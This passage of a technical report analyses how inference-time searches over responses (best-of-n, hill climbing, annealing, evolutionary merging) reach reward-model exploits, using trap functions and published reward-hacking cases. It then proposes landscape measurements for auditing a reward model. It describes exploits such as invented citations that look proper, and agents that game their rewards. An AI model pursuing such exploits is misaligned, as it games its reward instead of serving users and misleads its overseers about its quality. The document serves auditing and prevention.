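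Researchers have disagreed about how much deception explains why some problems are hard to search. Lehman and Stanley cite one view that the field overemphasizes deception and another that only problems with some deception are challenging. Forrest and Mitchell (1993), in *What Makes a Problem Hard for a Genetic Algorithm?*, concluded that several independent factors contribute to the difficulty. Lehman and Stanley call a problem deceptive when a reasonable evolutionary search fails to solve it in a reasonable time. This definition can't be used for forecasting, because applying it requires running the search.

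### Deceptive about quality, or about the exploit

With a reward model, the consequences depend on which candidate the uphill moves lead away from.

If the reward is deceptive about true quality, changes that increase the reward lead away from good responses and towards an exploit, so a search that is better at increasing it does more harm. The vague apology in the egg example is a small case. Dharna and colleagues describe a larger one, in which a team at OpenAI accidentally overoptimized a language model against a reward model for positive sentiment. The language model then steered its stories to wedding parties for every prompt tested, all of which were fiction. The transitions mostly made sense as storytelling, but at least one output ended its story and began an unrelated one about a wedding.

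An optimizer's starting point can determine whether it gets stuck on such an exploit. In another of Dharna and colleagues' cases, an agent learning to play Minecraft found a glitch that put an item in its inventory without crafting it. The reward function counted the item, but the agent could not use it to make anything else. A version pretrained only on the first few minutes of human games, when players reliably craft basic tools, did not get stuck this way. Both cases involved training, so they show that such slopes exist but not how often a search at inference time would follow them.

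If the reward is deceptive about an exploit, moves that increase the reward lead away from the exploit, which protects the user when the search is weak. Dharna and colleagues describe Motif, an agent whose task was to find the Oracle, a character deep in the dungeons of the video game NetHack. Motif succeeded 40% of the time by staying on the first level, eating a monster that causes hallucinations, and waiting until another monster looked like the Oracle. Earlier algorithms had not found this exploit, and Motif's developers suspect that its language-model-derived rewards made it explore more deeply. A weak search's failure to find an exploit is therefore poor evidence that a stronger search will also fail.

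### A trap with four features

The standard example of deception is the trap function. *Fitness Inheritance in the Bayesian Optimization Algorithm* (Pelikan and Sastry, 2004) uses a four-bit version, which scores 4 if all the bits are ones and otherwise 3 minus the number of ones.

Suppose the bits record whether a medical answer contains each of four invented details: a named study, a sample size, a percentage and a quotation. The reward model lowers its score for each detail when the set is incomplete, but gives its highest score to the exploit, in which all four appear together and resemble a proper citation.

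| Invented details | Combinations | Reward | Where steepest ascent ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 3 | No details |
| 1 | 4 | 2 | No details |
| 2 | 6 | 1 | No details |
| 3 | 4 | 0 | All four |
| 4 | 1 | 4 | All four |

Steepest ascent, which always takes the largest gain, reaches the exploit from 5 of the 16 starts. A climber that picks an improving move at random does worse, because when three details are present only one of its four improving moves completes the set. Its overall chance of reaching the exploit is 2 in 16.

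Only testing all four details together would reveal the exploit. When the reward is averaged over the remaining details, adding one detail lowers it from 1.5 to 1.125, adding two together lowers it from 2 to 1.25, and adding three lowers it from 2.5 to 2. Pelikan and Sastry likewise note that in traps generally, every statistic on fewer than four bits leads away from the optimum.

Suppose an answer has five such blocks, for 20 features in all, and becomes a serious exploit only when all five are complete. Steepest ascent succeeds from (5/16)^5, or 0.3%, of starts, and a single random draw succeeds about once in a million. The landscape has only 32 peaks, about a tenth of the 336 expected if the scores within each block were random. Deception can therefore make a fairly smooth landscape hard to search.

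These figures assume that each detail is present in half of the starting responses. If a language model included each detail only 10% of the time, steepest ascent would succeed from about 7 starts in 10 trillion, because most starts would be far from the exploit, where steepest ascent leads away from it.

*Scalability of Genetic Programming and Probabilistic Incremental Program Evolution* describes traps as adversarial tests designed to make local hill climbing fail. Nobody designs reward models to do this, so their landscapes are probably less deceptive than traps, but no published study appears to have checked.

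### The cost of each search

The table gives approximate averages for the five-block trap. Random responses contain each detail half the time, and annealing starts with none.

| Search | Candidates scored before the full exploit appears |
|---|---|
| Independent random draws | 1,050,000 |
| Steepest ascent with random restarts | 49,000 |
| Simulated annealing at a fixed temperature of 0.3 | 400,000 |
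| Simulated annealing at a fixed temperature of 1 | 6,000 |
| Swapping whole blocks among 100 random responses | 200 |

A climber that rarely succeeds can still find the exploit if it restarts many times. With a 0.3% chance of success per run, 100 runs find the exploit 26% of the time, and 1,000 runs find it 95% of the time. Restarts would be nearly useless if each detail were present only 10% of the time, because almost every run would begin on the wrong slope.

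To complete one block from nothing, annealing has to accept three losses of 1 point. The probability of accepting all three when they are proposed is exp(−3/T), which is 5% at T = 1 and 0.005% at T = 0.3. The crossing is slower than this probability alone suggests, because the search can turn back at every step and always accepts a proposal to do so. Completing a single block takes an average of about 100 proposals at T = 1 and 34,000 at T = 0.3, while random draws would take 16. Annealing is therefore faster only when there are several blocks and it can keep some while working on others.

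A high temperature also makes completed blocks easier to lose. In the long run, a block is complete 44% of the time at T = 1 and 96% of the time at T = 0.3. All five blocks are complete at once 1.6% of the time at T = 1, but that is enough if the search returns the best response it has found. The cooling schedule from the ANNETRON example lowers T from 1 to about 0.33 in five steps, which leaves almost no time to cross a valley by changing one feature at a time.

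### Deep valleys and wide valleys

A search can also cross a valley in a single jump, if one move changes several features. *How to Escape Local Optima in Black Box Optimisation* (Oliveto, Paixão and colleagues, 2017) compares jumping with the Metropolis rule (annealing at a fixed temperature) on valleys that lie along a path. It proves that a jumping search takes time that grows exponentially with the valley's width, while the time for the Metropolis rule depends mainly on the valley's depth.

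For example, suppose that a jumping search changes each of 20 features with probability 1/20.

- **A shallow valley ten changes wide, with a total loss of 1 point.** At T = 0.3, the losses contribute a factor of 3.6% to annealing's chances. One jump makes exactly the right ten changes about once in 17 trillion attempts.
- **A deep valley two changes wide, with a loss of 5 points.** Annealing's factor is about one in 17 million, while a jump succeeds about once in 1,000 attempts.

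A language model asked to rewrite a response can change many features at once, and the changes tend to go together. For example, a model that adds a study will often add a sample size and a percentage too. A search that uses such rewrites might therefore face no valley in the four-detail trap, because a single rewrite could add all four details. This is a conjecture, but an auditor can test it by counting how often rewrites add all four.

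Annealing's ability to accept losses is less of an advantage than it appears. Doerr, El Ghazi El Houssaini and colleagues (2023), in *How Well Does the Metropolis Algorithm Cope With Local Optima?*, studied "cliff" landscapes, where the score rises steadily towards the optimum except for one drop, so a search has to accept only one loss. They proved that on most of these landscapes the Metropolis rule, even at its best temperature, is slower than a simple search that never accepts a loss but sometimes changes several features at once. After accepting the drop, the Metropolis search usually returns to the cliff before it gets far enough away.

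The result reverses on some landscapes. *Choosing the Right Algorithm With Hints From Complexity Theory* (2021) studies one with many false peaks, each only two changes from a better candidate. Searches that never accept a loss need on the order of n³ steps or more there, where n is the number of features. Doerr and colleagues report that the Metropolis rule is faster on this landscape by roughly a factor of n. So knowing that a search uses annealing is not enough to predict whether it will reach an exploit behind a valley.

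### Joining solved blocks

Evolutionary search has another way across, because crossover, the step that combines two parents, can bring together blocks that different parents have completed. Suppose one response has completed the first three blocks of the trap and another the last two, and neither has any details in its remaining blocks. If crossover takes each whole block from either parent at random, it assembles the full exploit with probability (1/2)^5, or about 3%. If it chooses each of the 20 features separately, the probability is about one in a million, no better than a random draw.

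*Analyzing the Runtime of the Gene-pool Optimal Mixing Evolutionary Algorithm (GOMEA)* (Qiao and Gallagher, 2024) derives upper bounds on the number of candidates scored when a problem has m blocks of k bits. The bound is proportional to m³2^k when the algorithm knows the blocks and swaps them intact, and to ln(m)(mk)^k for mutation alone. With five blocks of four bits and constants ignored, these come to 2,000 and about 260,000, though the ratio of two upper bounds is not a proven speed-up. In an experiment with six four-bit blocks, an algorithm that mixed individual bits found the optimum about half the time, even with a population large enough to contain every solved block and ten times the time limit.

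Swapping the wrong group of features can also undo progress. Suppose a response has one complete block, worth 4, and another with three details, worth 0. Replacing both with empty blocks, worth 3 each, raises the total from 4 to 6, so the search accepts the swap and loses the complete block.

When a language model merges responses, the blocks are unknown and no fixed rule determines what stays together. Copying whole paragraphs would preserve an invented citation contained in one of them, while rewriting every sentence might break the citation up or complete it. GENETRON prompts the language model to resolve contradictions, which could have either effect. Auditors can measure this by merging pairs of responses that contain known features and recording which features survive together.

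### Searches that keep what scores badly

Novelty search ignores the score and favours candidates that behave differently from earlier ones. Lehman and Stanley define the novelty of a candidate x as

ρ(x) = (1/k) Σ dist(x, μ_i),

the average distance from x to the k most similar behaviours that the search has seen. Deception has no effect on this measure because it contains no reward.

Lehman and Stanley tested the idea by evolving neural networks to steer a simulated robot through mazes whose dead ends lay close to the goal. The ordinary search scored each network by the robot's final distance from the goal, while novelty search rewarded stopping in new places. In the harder maze, novelty search succeeded in 39 of 40 runs and the ordinary search in 3. Choosing parents at random succeeded in 4, so selecting by distance did no better than chance.

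Removing two of the maze's outer walls eliminated novelty search's advantage. It then succeeded in 5 of 100 runs and the ordinary search in 2, which is not a significant difference. Robots could always find a new place to stop by wandering around outside the maze. Text may resemble the open maze, because a response can differ from all earlier ones in endless irrelevant ways. A pure novelty search over responses might therefore rarely reach an exploit or a good answer.

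Quality-diversity search keeps the best candidate it has found in each category, even if that candidate scores low. Suppose we group responses in the four-bit trap by their number of invented details. The search keeps a response with one detail because that category is otherwise empty, then uses it as a parent for responses with two. Starting from no details, it reaches all four after about 26 proposals on average. A deeper valley would not slow it down, because it never compares the scores of responses with different numbers of details.

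This example is favourable because its categories match the steps to the exploit. Categories based on topic or tone might not help. But a developer who adds diversity to find better answers may also remove a barrier that had kept a climber away from exploits. The Rainbow Teaming search filled its grid with prompts that fooled the reward model, so a quality-diversity search can find exploits. Nobody established whether it crossed valleys to reach them.

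### Drift on plateaus

Neutral moves can link many candidates with the same score into a plateau. Plateaus are harmless where the edits preserve meaning but dangerous where the reward model is insensitive to edits that change it. Because r = u + e, a search moving along a plateau can lose quality u with no drop in its score r, as the reward error e rises by the same amount.

Suppose a response states ten facts and the reward model gives it the same score whether they are right or wrong. Each edit picks one fact at random and switches it from right to wrong or back. If all ten facts start out right, about 66% are right on average after five edits and 55% after ten. The reward never changes, so the search is not following an exploit. A language model that tends to correct mistakes would slow or reverse the decline in accuracy, while random edits would speed it up, because most facts have many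 more wrong versions than right ones.

Drift can also lead a search to an exploit. Suppose that a further change raises the reward only if three particular facts are wrong. A climber that accepts only strict improvements never gets all three wrong, but one that also accepts ties does so after about 33 edits on average. If the rewarded change instead required one exact combination of 20 features, drifting would take over a million edits, slightly more than random sampling. Plateaus help a search most when many of their candidates lie next to a rewarded change.

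The acceptance rule determines what counts as flat. Reward models give scores with many decimal places, so exact ties are rare. At T = 0.3, annealing accepts a loss of 0.02 about 94% of the time, so a slope that small barely affects its path. In GENETRON's tournaments, a lead of 0.02 wins as surely as a lead of 5. A tiny but consistent error could therefore steer an evolutionary search through a region where annealing would move almost at random.

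In a population, drift also makes crossover more powerful. Opris, Lengler and Sudholt (2024), in *A Tight O(4^k/p_c) Runtime Bound for a (μ+1) GA on Jump_k*, study a landscape where the search reaches a plateau with k features still missing, and only adding all k at once raises the score further. With n features, a search that uses mutation alone needs on the order of n^k steps. But on the plateau, drift leaves different candidates missing different features. If two parents have no missing features in common, they differ at only 2k positions, and crossover takes the right value at all of them with probability 4^(−k). For n = 100 and k = 4, such a crossover has a 1 in 256 chance of succeeding, while mutation alone needs about 100 million steps.

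The algorithm in the proof makes several offspring from each pair of parents and keeps the best, much as GENETRON does. But the theorem requires a population at least on the order of k × n, or hundreds of candidates in this example. The necessary diversity might never develop with only 16 responses per prompt, as in MEMETRON's experiment, and with selection acting on tiny differences in reward.

### Which searches reach which exploits

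In the table, "derived" means an entry follows from a theorem or a calculation on an abstract landscape. "Observed" means it was seen in an experiment, but not one that used a preference reward model over text. "Conjectured" means it is an inference about searches in which a language model makes the moves.

| Location of the exploit | Sampling | Hill climbing | Annealing | Evolution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
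| At the top of a steady slope | Rarely finds it if it takes many unlikely changes (derived) | Reaches it one change at a time (derived) | Reaches it if the temperature is low compared with the gain per change (derived) | Reaches it, and merging responses speeds up the climb (conjectured) |
| On an isolated spike | Finds it in proportion to the number of draws (derived) | Finds it only from a neighbouring response (derived) | Has no slope to follow, so does about as well as random draws at best (derived) | Can find it when one edit is enough, as two of Poudel and colleagues' four program searches did (observed) |
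| On a wide peak behind a valley | Can land on the far side but does not climb from there (derived) | Reaches it only from starts on the far side, so restarts help (derived) | Crosses shallow valleys, but the time grows exponentially with depth (derived) | Rarely crosses when guided by score alone, as in 3 of 40 maze runs (observed). Merges that keep blocks intact may cross more often (conjectured) |
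| Beyond a plateau | Is unaffected by the flat ground (derived) | Stops if it requires a gain and drifts if it accepts ties (derived) | Drifts, since it accepts every tie (derived) | Drifts and spreads out, after which crossover can jump a gap if the population is large (derived). Small populations of merged responses may lack the diversity (conjectured) |

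## Measuring the landscape before deployment

Knowing which searches reach which exploits helps an auditor only if they can measure the landscape of the particular reward model. Most of the tools for this come from research on genetic algorithms and biology. Applying them to a preference reward model means extrapolating from other landscapes.

### The order of work

1. Fix the prompts, the moves and the version of the reward model. The prompts should be a random sample of those expected in deployment, because risk varies between prompts.
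2. Run random walks with the real moves. Start from a response sampled from the base model, apply a move, accept the result whatever its score, and repeat. If the move merges two responses, pick the second parent at random from the starting responses.
3. Score every response with the reward model.
4. Score a subset with the held-out score, including pairs one move apart, and rate some responses twice.
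5. Put the held-out score on the reward model's scale to obtain u, and subtract it from r to obtain e.
6. Compute each statistic for r, u and e separately. To find the margin of error, resample whole prompts, since responses to the same prompt are not independent.
7. Run hill climbs, then repeat the measurements around the responses where they end.

One way to do step 5 is to regress the reward on the held-out score across the starting responses, with the fitted value as u and the remainder as e. The auditor should use the same conversion for all later responses.

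Step 6 requires subtracting each prompt's average score first, because prompts have different baselines. Suppose the neighbour correlation within every prompt is 0.5, but differences between prompts account for 80% of the variance in the pooled scores. The pooled correlation is then 0.9, which makes a fairly rugged landscape look smooth.

Noise in the held-out score causes the opposite problem, because it looks like rugged error. If a rating is u plus noise, the measured error is e minus that noise, which is unrelated from one response to the next. Noise with the same variance as the true error halves the error's measured neighbour correlation. The auditor can correct for this by having responses rated twice. Half the average squared difference between the two ratings of a response estimates the noise variance, which the auditor can subtract from the variance of the measured error. Repeat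 ratings cannot reveal errors that the held-out score shares with the reward model, and those make e look smaller than it is.

The table gives an illustrative budget for one prompt.

| Data | Reward calls | Held-out ratings | Use |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 random walks of ten moves | 220 | 60, plus 20 repeats | Autocorrelation, variogram, fitness-distance correlation, neutral moves |
| 30 hill climbs of up to 100 proposals | 3,030 | 30, at the endpoints | Local optima and basins |
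| 56 combinations of ten features, four rewrites each | 224 | Up to 64, for the five largest interactions | Epistasis |
| 1,000 independent samples | 1,000 | 30 | Tail of the reward error |

For 100 prompts, this comes to about 447,000 reward calls and 20,400 ratings. The ratings will probably be the main expense if people supply them.

### An invented walk

Suppose a random walk visits 12 responses with these invented scores.

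| Step | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| u | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 7 | 6 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| e | 0.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| r | 2.5 | 3.5 | 3.5 | 4.5 | 5.5 | 7.5 | 6.5 | 6.5 | 5.5 | 4.5 | 2.5 | 1.5 |

| Statistic | u | e | r |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variance | 2.92 | 0.25 | 3.17 |
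| Neighbour correlation | 0.68 | 0.08 | 0.63 |
| Correlation length, in moves | 2.6 | 0.4 | 2.2 |
| Average squared change per move | 0.91 | 0.45 | 1.36 |

The reward looks fairly smooth, while the error is close to random from one response to the next. Error accounts for 8% of the variance in reward but a third of the average squared change in reward per move. Across these 12 responses, an extra point of reward goes with 0.92 extra points of quality on average, but when a single move raises reward by 1 point, quality rises by only 0.67 points on average.

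The 0.67 is the covariance of the one-move changes in u and r, divided by the variance of the change in r. It is probably the most useful number from the walks. Once the scale is right, random noise in the ratings widens its margin of error but doesn't bias it.

### Autocorrelation along a walk

Writing f for whichever of r, u and e is under study, the autocorrelation at a separation of s moves is

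ρ(s) = Σ (f_t − f̄)(f_(t+s) − f̄) / Σ (f_t − f̄)²,

where f_t is the score after t moves and f̄ is the average. The value at s = 1 is the neighbour correlation. Weinberger (1990), in *Correlated and Uncorrelated Fitness Landscapes and How to Tell the Difference*, showed that on a wide class of landscapes ρ(s) falls roughly exponentially with s. One number then describes the whole curve, the correlation length −1/ln ρ(1), which is how many moves it takes for the correlation to fall to 37%. A longer correlation length means a smoother landscape.

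Weinberger tested this on NK landscapes with 96 sites, using walks of 2,048 steps. For K = 2, 8 and 48, the measured correlation lengths were 25, 11 and 1.4, against predictions of 31, 11 and 1.4. Even with a long walk, the measurement for the smoothest landscape (K = 2) was about 20% below the prediction. Short walks tend to underestimate smoothness, because a walk that stays in one region has an average close to all of its scores. In the invented walk, u changes by 1 at almost every step, yet its neighbour correlation is only 0.68. Using the average over all of a prompt's walks reduces this bias.

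The method assumes that the landscape has the same statistics everywhere and that the steps of the walk don't depend on the score. Searches over text can easily violate both assumptions. A language model prompted to improve a response drifts towards better ones, and this trend distorts the autocorrelation. An ordinary correlation between the scores of the starting responses and those of their first rewrites is safer, because it subtracts a separate average from each group, so a uniform improvement has no effect on it.

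*ReEvo* (Ye, Wang and colleagues, 2024) adapted the method to a language model that rewrites programs for solving routing problems. It defines a program's neighbours as the programs that the model has more than some small probability of writing from it. The correlation length was 0.28 when the model just combined the last two programs and 1.28 when it first received written reflections on why one had done better. These lengths correspond to neighbour correlations of roughly 0.03 and 0.46. Each length is an average over three 40-step walks, and a correlation estimated from one such walk has a sampling error of about 0.16 when the true correlation is near zero. The prompts also stated which program had scored better, so the walks were not independent of the score. The comparison suggests that editing a prompt can change how rugged a landscape is, but it is weak evidence for the size of the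 change.

Search can progress quickly even when neighbour correlation is low. *Fitness Distance Correlation Analysis* (Altenberg, 1997) describes a case in which better parents do not have better offspring on average, but their offspring vary more. The correlation is zero, yet a search that keeps the best offspring improves quickly. An auditor should therefore also record how often a move raises the score, separately for low-scoring and high-scoring starting points.

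Weinberger's theory provides a benchmark for that share. If scores are normally distributed with a correlation of 0.8 between neighbours, the neighbours of a response 2 standard deviations above the mean will average 1.6 above it, with a standard deviation of 0.6 in the same units. About 25% of moves should then raise the score. A much higher share among high-scoring responses would mean that the landscape's structure varies with score, and that statistics from ordinary responses don't reliably predict the later stages of the search.

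### The variogram and its intercept

The variogram comes from geostatistics, where it describes how quickly ore grades or rainfall change with distance. It is half the average squared difference between the scores of candidates a distance d apart:

γ(d) = (1/2|P_d|) Σ (f_i − f_j)²,

where the sum covers all pairs in P_d, the set of pairs about that far apart. On a smooth landscape γ starts low and rises slowly. A common model is

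γ(d) = c₀ + c₁(1 − exp(−d/a)),

in which a is the range, a counterpart to the correlation length, and c₀ is the intercept, or "nugget". The distance can be a number of moves or a difference between embeddings, the numerical summaries of meaning that a language model computes. Embeddings let an auditor compare responses from different walks, but they can be misleading. Deleting a "not" may barely change an embedding while reversing the advice.

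Much of the intercept for the held-out score is probably measurement noise, which is the usual interpretation. But a reward model normally gives the same text the same score every time, so the intercept in the variogram of r measures jumps in reward between responses closer together than any in the sample. A large intercept for r therefore suggests that tiny edits can change the reward considerably.

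*SAGE* applied this method to prompts, with task accuracy as the score. The direct autocorrelation estimator had produced spurious negative values because the prompts formed clusters with different strategies and average accuracies. For example, if two equally sized clusters average 60% and 80%, with a standard deviation of 5 points within each, pairs that span the clusters have a correlation of −0.8, even if accuracy changes smoothly within each cluster.

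The variogram does not fully remove this effect. In the same example, γ is 0.0225 for pairs that span the clusters, well above the overall variance of 0.0125, so the implied correlation is still negative. The negative values disappear when SAGE fits the exponential curve, which cannot produce them. An auditor who suspects clusters should compute the variogram within each cluster, or only along individual walks.

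The fitted ranges were 0.17 and 0.18 in embedding distance for two tasks and 0.66 for the third. The 85 prompts for the first task make 3,570 pairs but have only 85 separate accuracy scores, so the estimates are less precise than they would be with 3,570 independent pairs. SAGE allows for this by resampling prompts instead of pairs. Every prompt had been among the best two at some point in a search, so the ranges describe prompts that survived selection, and prompts that failed might have given different ones. SAGE reports the correlation at distance d as exp(−d/a), but for two different prompts the fitted model multiplies this by c₁/(c₀ + c₁), which lowers the correlation whenever the intercept c₀ is positive.

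### Distance to exploits and to good responses

Fitness-distance correlation is the ordinary correlation between candidates' scores and their distances from a chosen target:

FDC = Cov(f, d) / (σ_f σ_d).

A negative value means that scores rise towards the target. The usual rule is that −0.15 or below indicates an easy search, 0.15 or above indicates a misleading one, and values in between require inspecting the scatter plot. Forrest and Jones (1995) introduced the measure for problems whose best solutions were already known.

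An auditor of a reward model can use both known exploits and good responses as targets. The egg example has four responses, with distance counted in moves.

| Landscape | Correlation with distance from the vague apology | Correlation with distance from the plain correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| True quality u | 0.83 | −0.83 |
| Reward error e | −0.85 | 0.85 |
| Reward r | −0.19 | 0.19 |

Quality rises strongly towards the correct answer and error rises strongly towards the exploit. They nearly cancel in the reward, which leaves a slight slope towards the exploit.

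Finding the target can take more computation than the rest of the audit. Yan, Zhao and colleagues (2021) did not know the best settings for a panel that reflects radio signals, so in *Hybrid Beamforming for RIS-Aided Communications* they used the best result from 100 runs of a genetic algorithm as a stand-in. Each run had 200 candidates and up to 10,000 generations, for as many as 200 million evaluations in total. Doing the same for a reward model would mean running the search that the audit is meant to forecast. Using exploits from earlier searches or attacks as targets takes less computation, but it can't show whether the reward rises towards an exploit that nobody has found.

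The distance measure must also suit the way the search moves. Altenberg built a problem in which a string scores higher the fewer times it switches between 0 and 1, adjusted so that the number of bits separating a string from the best one gives no useful guidance. The correlation was close to zero and the scatter plot showed no pattern, so the rule predicted a hard search. Yet a genetic algorithm that used only crossover found the best 50-bit string in 41% of runs, after scoring about a billionth of all possible strings. Counting distance in crossovers instead of bits gave the right prediction.

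When a search merges responses, there is no simple distance between two responses, because the result of a merger depends on both parents. A rough substitute is the number of the exploit's features that a response lacks. One can test it by checking whether responses that lack fewer of these features produce the exploit more often when merged.

### Neutral moves

The neutral share is the proportion of moves that change the score by no more than a tolerance ε:

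ν = (number of moves with |Δf| ≤ ε) / (number of moves).

The neutral share can separate landscapes that autocorrelation does not. *Diagnosing Optimizer-Landscape Interaction via Representation in Subset Selection Multitasking* (Iman, Wei and Ahn, 2026) compared five ways of encoding piano fingerings as numbers, using 50 random walks of 5,000 points for each. All five had neighbour correlations above 0.90, and the neutral share distinguished them most clearly.

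Iman and colleagues set the tolerance ε to 0.1% of the gap between the largest and smallest changes in score. With a reward model, a single exploit could inflate ε. If changes normally run from −3 to 3, ε is 0.006, but one jump of 50 points raises it to 0.053. The search's acceptance rule is a better basis for ε. Reasonable choices are 0.05T for annealing at temperature T, which accepts a loss of that size about 95% of the time, and a value close to zero for tournaments.

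To tell whether a plateau is harmful, the auditor needs the average change in u over the neutral moves as well as the neutral share in r. The auditor should leave out rewrites that return the same text, since they make the plateau look larger without moving the search.

### Local optima and basins

To map the peaks, an auditor starts hill climbs from many sampled responses and records where each one ends. The share of climbs that end at a peak estimates the size of its basin, weighted by how often the base model generates each starting response. Two climbs will rarely end at the same text, so the auditor has to group the endpoints, for instance by the type of exploit they contain, and the number of peaks will depend on the grouping.

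*Analysis of adaptive walks on NK fitness landscapes with different interaction schemes* (2015) records the length and final height of three kinds of uphill walk. It finds that the distribution of peaks is especially sensitive to which sites interact. This is a reason to run uphill walks instead of inferring the number of peaks from average ruggedness.

Small numbers of climbs leave wide margins of error:

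- If 100 climbs find no exploit, the exploits' combined basin could still cover up to 3% of starts, at 95% confidence.
- If 30 proposals from a response all fail to raise its reward, up to about 10% of possible moves could still do so.
- If 40 of 100 climbs end at peaks that no other climb reached, the next climb has roughly a 40% chance of ending at a new peak. This is known as the Good–Turing estimate.

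Basins depend on the search procedure, so an auditor of an annealing or evolutionary search should repeat the exercise with short runs of that same search.

### Interactions between changes

For two changes a and b to a baseline response, the pairwise epistasis is

r(ab) − r(a) − r(b) + r(0),

where r(0) is the baseline's reward and r(ab) is the reward with both changes. Zero means that the effects simply add. In the egg example, with the plain correct answer as the baseline, it is 7 − 5 − 2 + 6 = 6, all of which comes from the reward error. An auditor could therefore search for large interactions in r, which need no ratings, and then rate the responses involved to see which ones come from e.

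Testing 20 changes individually and in pairs, along with the unchanged response, takes 211 combinations. Adding all triples takes another 1,140. Rewriting a response to add one feature also tends to change other things, so each combination needs several versions. If the rewards for versions of the same combination have a standard deviation of 0.5, estimating the interaction between two changes from one version of each of the four relevant combinations gives a standard error of 1. Averaging 16 versions of each reduces it to 0.25.

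Pairwise tests can miss an exploit completely. In the four-detail trap from the section on deception, the pairwise epistasis measured from a baseline of no invented details is 1 − 2 − 2 + 3 = 0 for every pair.

Sparse interaction methods look for larger groups of features without testing every combination. They write the reward as a sum of terms, one for each group, and assume that only a few terms matter. With 20 features there are 1,048,576 possible terms, but the reward in the five-block trap needs only 76 of them. SPEX, a 2025 method for explaining language model outputs, uses this assumption to find interactions in inputs with around a thousand features. It scores many versions of an input with different parts missing, then works out which few terms could have produced the scores.

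Such a method would likely have two problems when applied to a reward model. Removing words can damage the text, and the reward score may change because of the damage instead of the missing feature. The method also depends on sparsity, so it would miss an exploit that appears only with one exact combination of all 20 features. The effect of that exploit is spread evenly over all 1,048,576 terms, each too small to detect.

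### The tail of the reward error

The Hill estimator is a standard way to measure how heavy the tail of the reward error is. It sorts the errors from largest to smallest and computes

1/α = (1/k) Σ ln(e_(i) / e_(k+1)),

where the sum covers the k largest errors. A smaller α means a heavier tail. Student's t-distribution with three degrees of freedom, the heavy-tailed case in the section on repeated sampling, has an α of 3. With a light tail, α keeps rising as the auditor restricts the estimate to more extreme errors. With 50 errors, the standard error is about 14% of α.

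The largest errors are hard to find because the auditor cannot compute e without a rating. Under the budget above, the auditor rates the ten responses with the highest rewards out of 1,000 and 20 chosen at random from the rest. Each of the 20 represents about 50 unrated responses, so one large error among them can change the estimate a lot. Adding a constant to every error also changes α, so the result depends on how the auditor set the scale.

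Independent samples cannot show errors that occur only in edited responses. For a local search, the auditor should also use the rated pairs from the walks to examine the tail of the one-move changes in e. If a few changes are very large and many are small, the average gain in quality per point of reward is a poor guide to the moves the search is most likely to select.

### Measurements on language tasks

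The published measurements on language tasks cover prompts and programs. None maps responses scored by a preference reward model, but they are still useful evidence of how the methods behave on text.

*Characterizing Fitness Landscape Structures in Prompt Engineering* (Hintze, 2025) measured two sets of prompts that asked a model to find errors in short statements. The first set contained all 1,024 combinations of ten error types in a fixed template. For the second, a novelty search generated 1,000 prompts that were as different from one another as possible. Small Llama 3.2 models carried out the task and graded the results.

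Over the first set of prompts, the correlation in accuracy fell smoothly as embedding distance grew. Over the second, it was low for similar prompts, peaked at a distance of about 0.3 and then fell again. Hintze concludes that the first landscape is smooth and the second rugged. The task and the models were the same, so the difference came from how the prompts were chosen.

The verdict also depends on what "smooth" means. In Hintze's charts, correlations over the first set stay below about 0.2, while those over the second rise above 0.5. The first set is the "smooth" one despite its weaker correlations, because the label describes the shape of the curve. Noise may explain part of this. With 200 test statements, chance alone could produce a standard deviation of up to about 3.5 points in accuracy. Accuracy in the first set stayed close to 50%, so this noise would be a large share of the small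 differences between prompts. In the second set, the novelty search removed prompts that resembled others, so the correlation at short distances is probably calculated from few pairs.

Hintze also ran random walks from the 50 worst prompts in each set, with a limit on step size. In the first set, a limit of 0.063 was enough to raise the best accuracy found from 46% to 61%. In the second, the best accuracy stayed at about 9% until the limit reached 0.4 to 0.5, then rose to 54%. Hintze attributes the delay to local optima, but the walks accepted every step regardless of accuracy, so local optima could not have stopped them. A simpler explanation is that the prompts were too far apart. The closest two in the second set differed by 0.102, so no walk could take a step when the limit was lower than that. An auditor who looks for neighbours among a diverse sample of responses would have the same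 problem, which is a reason to generate neighbours with the search's own moves.

*Fitness Landscape of Large Language Model-Assisted Automated Algorithm Search* links each program to the programs that a language model wrote from it, instead of using embeddings. The study logged evolutionary searches of up to 2,000 programs on six tasks, and compared six language models on one of those tasks. The distribution of scores differed greatly between tasks. On several tasks, about 80% of programs scored in the best fifth of the range, while on a curve-fitting task 98% were far from the best. On a control task, almost no programs had intermediate scores.

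These links come from a search that favoured good parents, so they cover promising regions more thoroughly than a random walk would. On the travelling salesman problem, the average number of links per program ranged from 2.2 to 4.8 depending on the language model. The study also reports the density and clustering of the links. All three measures describe how the search moved and are calculated without using the programs' scores.

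## Testing whether the measurements predict overoptimization

Measuring one reward model's landscape takes about 20,000 ratings, so it is worth doing only if the results predict overoptimization better than simpler statistics do. Nobody appears to have published that comparison. The closest studies concern reinforcement learning, gradient-based attacks, and images.

### A test that could fail

A fair test needs many reward models, because each supplies only one set of landscape statistics and one outcome per search. Suppose a researcher trains 60, one for each combination of four base models, five preference datasets and three random seeds. The researcher measures each model's landscape on 100 prompts, then runs best-of-n, hill climbing, annealing and evolutionary search on another 100, with budgets of 16, 64, 256, 1,024 and 4,096 scored candidates, and rates the response each search returns.

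Random walks accept every move, so all 60 reward models can score the same walks, and raters need to judge them only once. The searches need more, about 106 million reward calls and 120,000 ratings. A stronger model would probably have to supply most of the ratings, with people checking a sample.

The outcomes to record are the budget at which the held-out score peaks and how far the score falls from that peak to the largest budget. Some searches will still be improving at 4,096 candidates, and the researcher should record their peaks as "above 4,096". The fall is easy to overestimate, because the highest of five noisy averages tends to be above its true value. If quality did not change with budget and each average had an independent standard error of 0.1, the peak would exceed the final value by 0.12 on average. Choosing the peak budget on half of the prompts and measuring the fall on the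 other half removes this bias.

The researcher then fits two forecasts to reward models from three of the base models, one using simple predictors and the other adding landscape statistics, and tests both on reward models from the fourth. If the second forecast is no more accurate, the landscape statistics have failed. The researcher must choose these statistics in advance, because even if 20 independent statistics were all useless, there would be a 64% chance that at least one passed a 5% significance test. With 60 reward models, a correlation has to exceed about 0.25 to be significant. If reward models that differ only in their seed behave almost identically, the effective number is closer to 20 and the threshold rises to 0.44.

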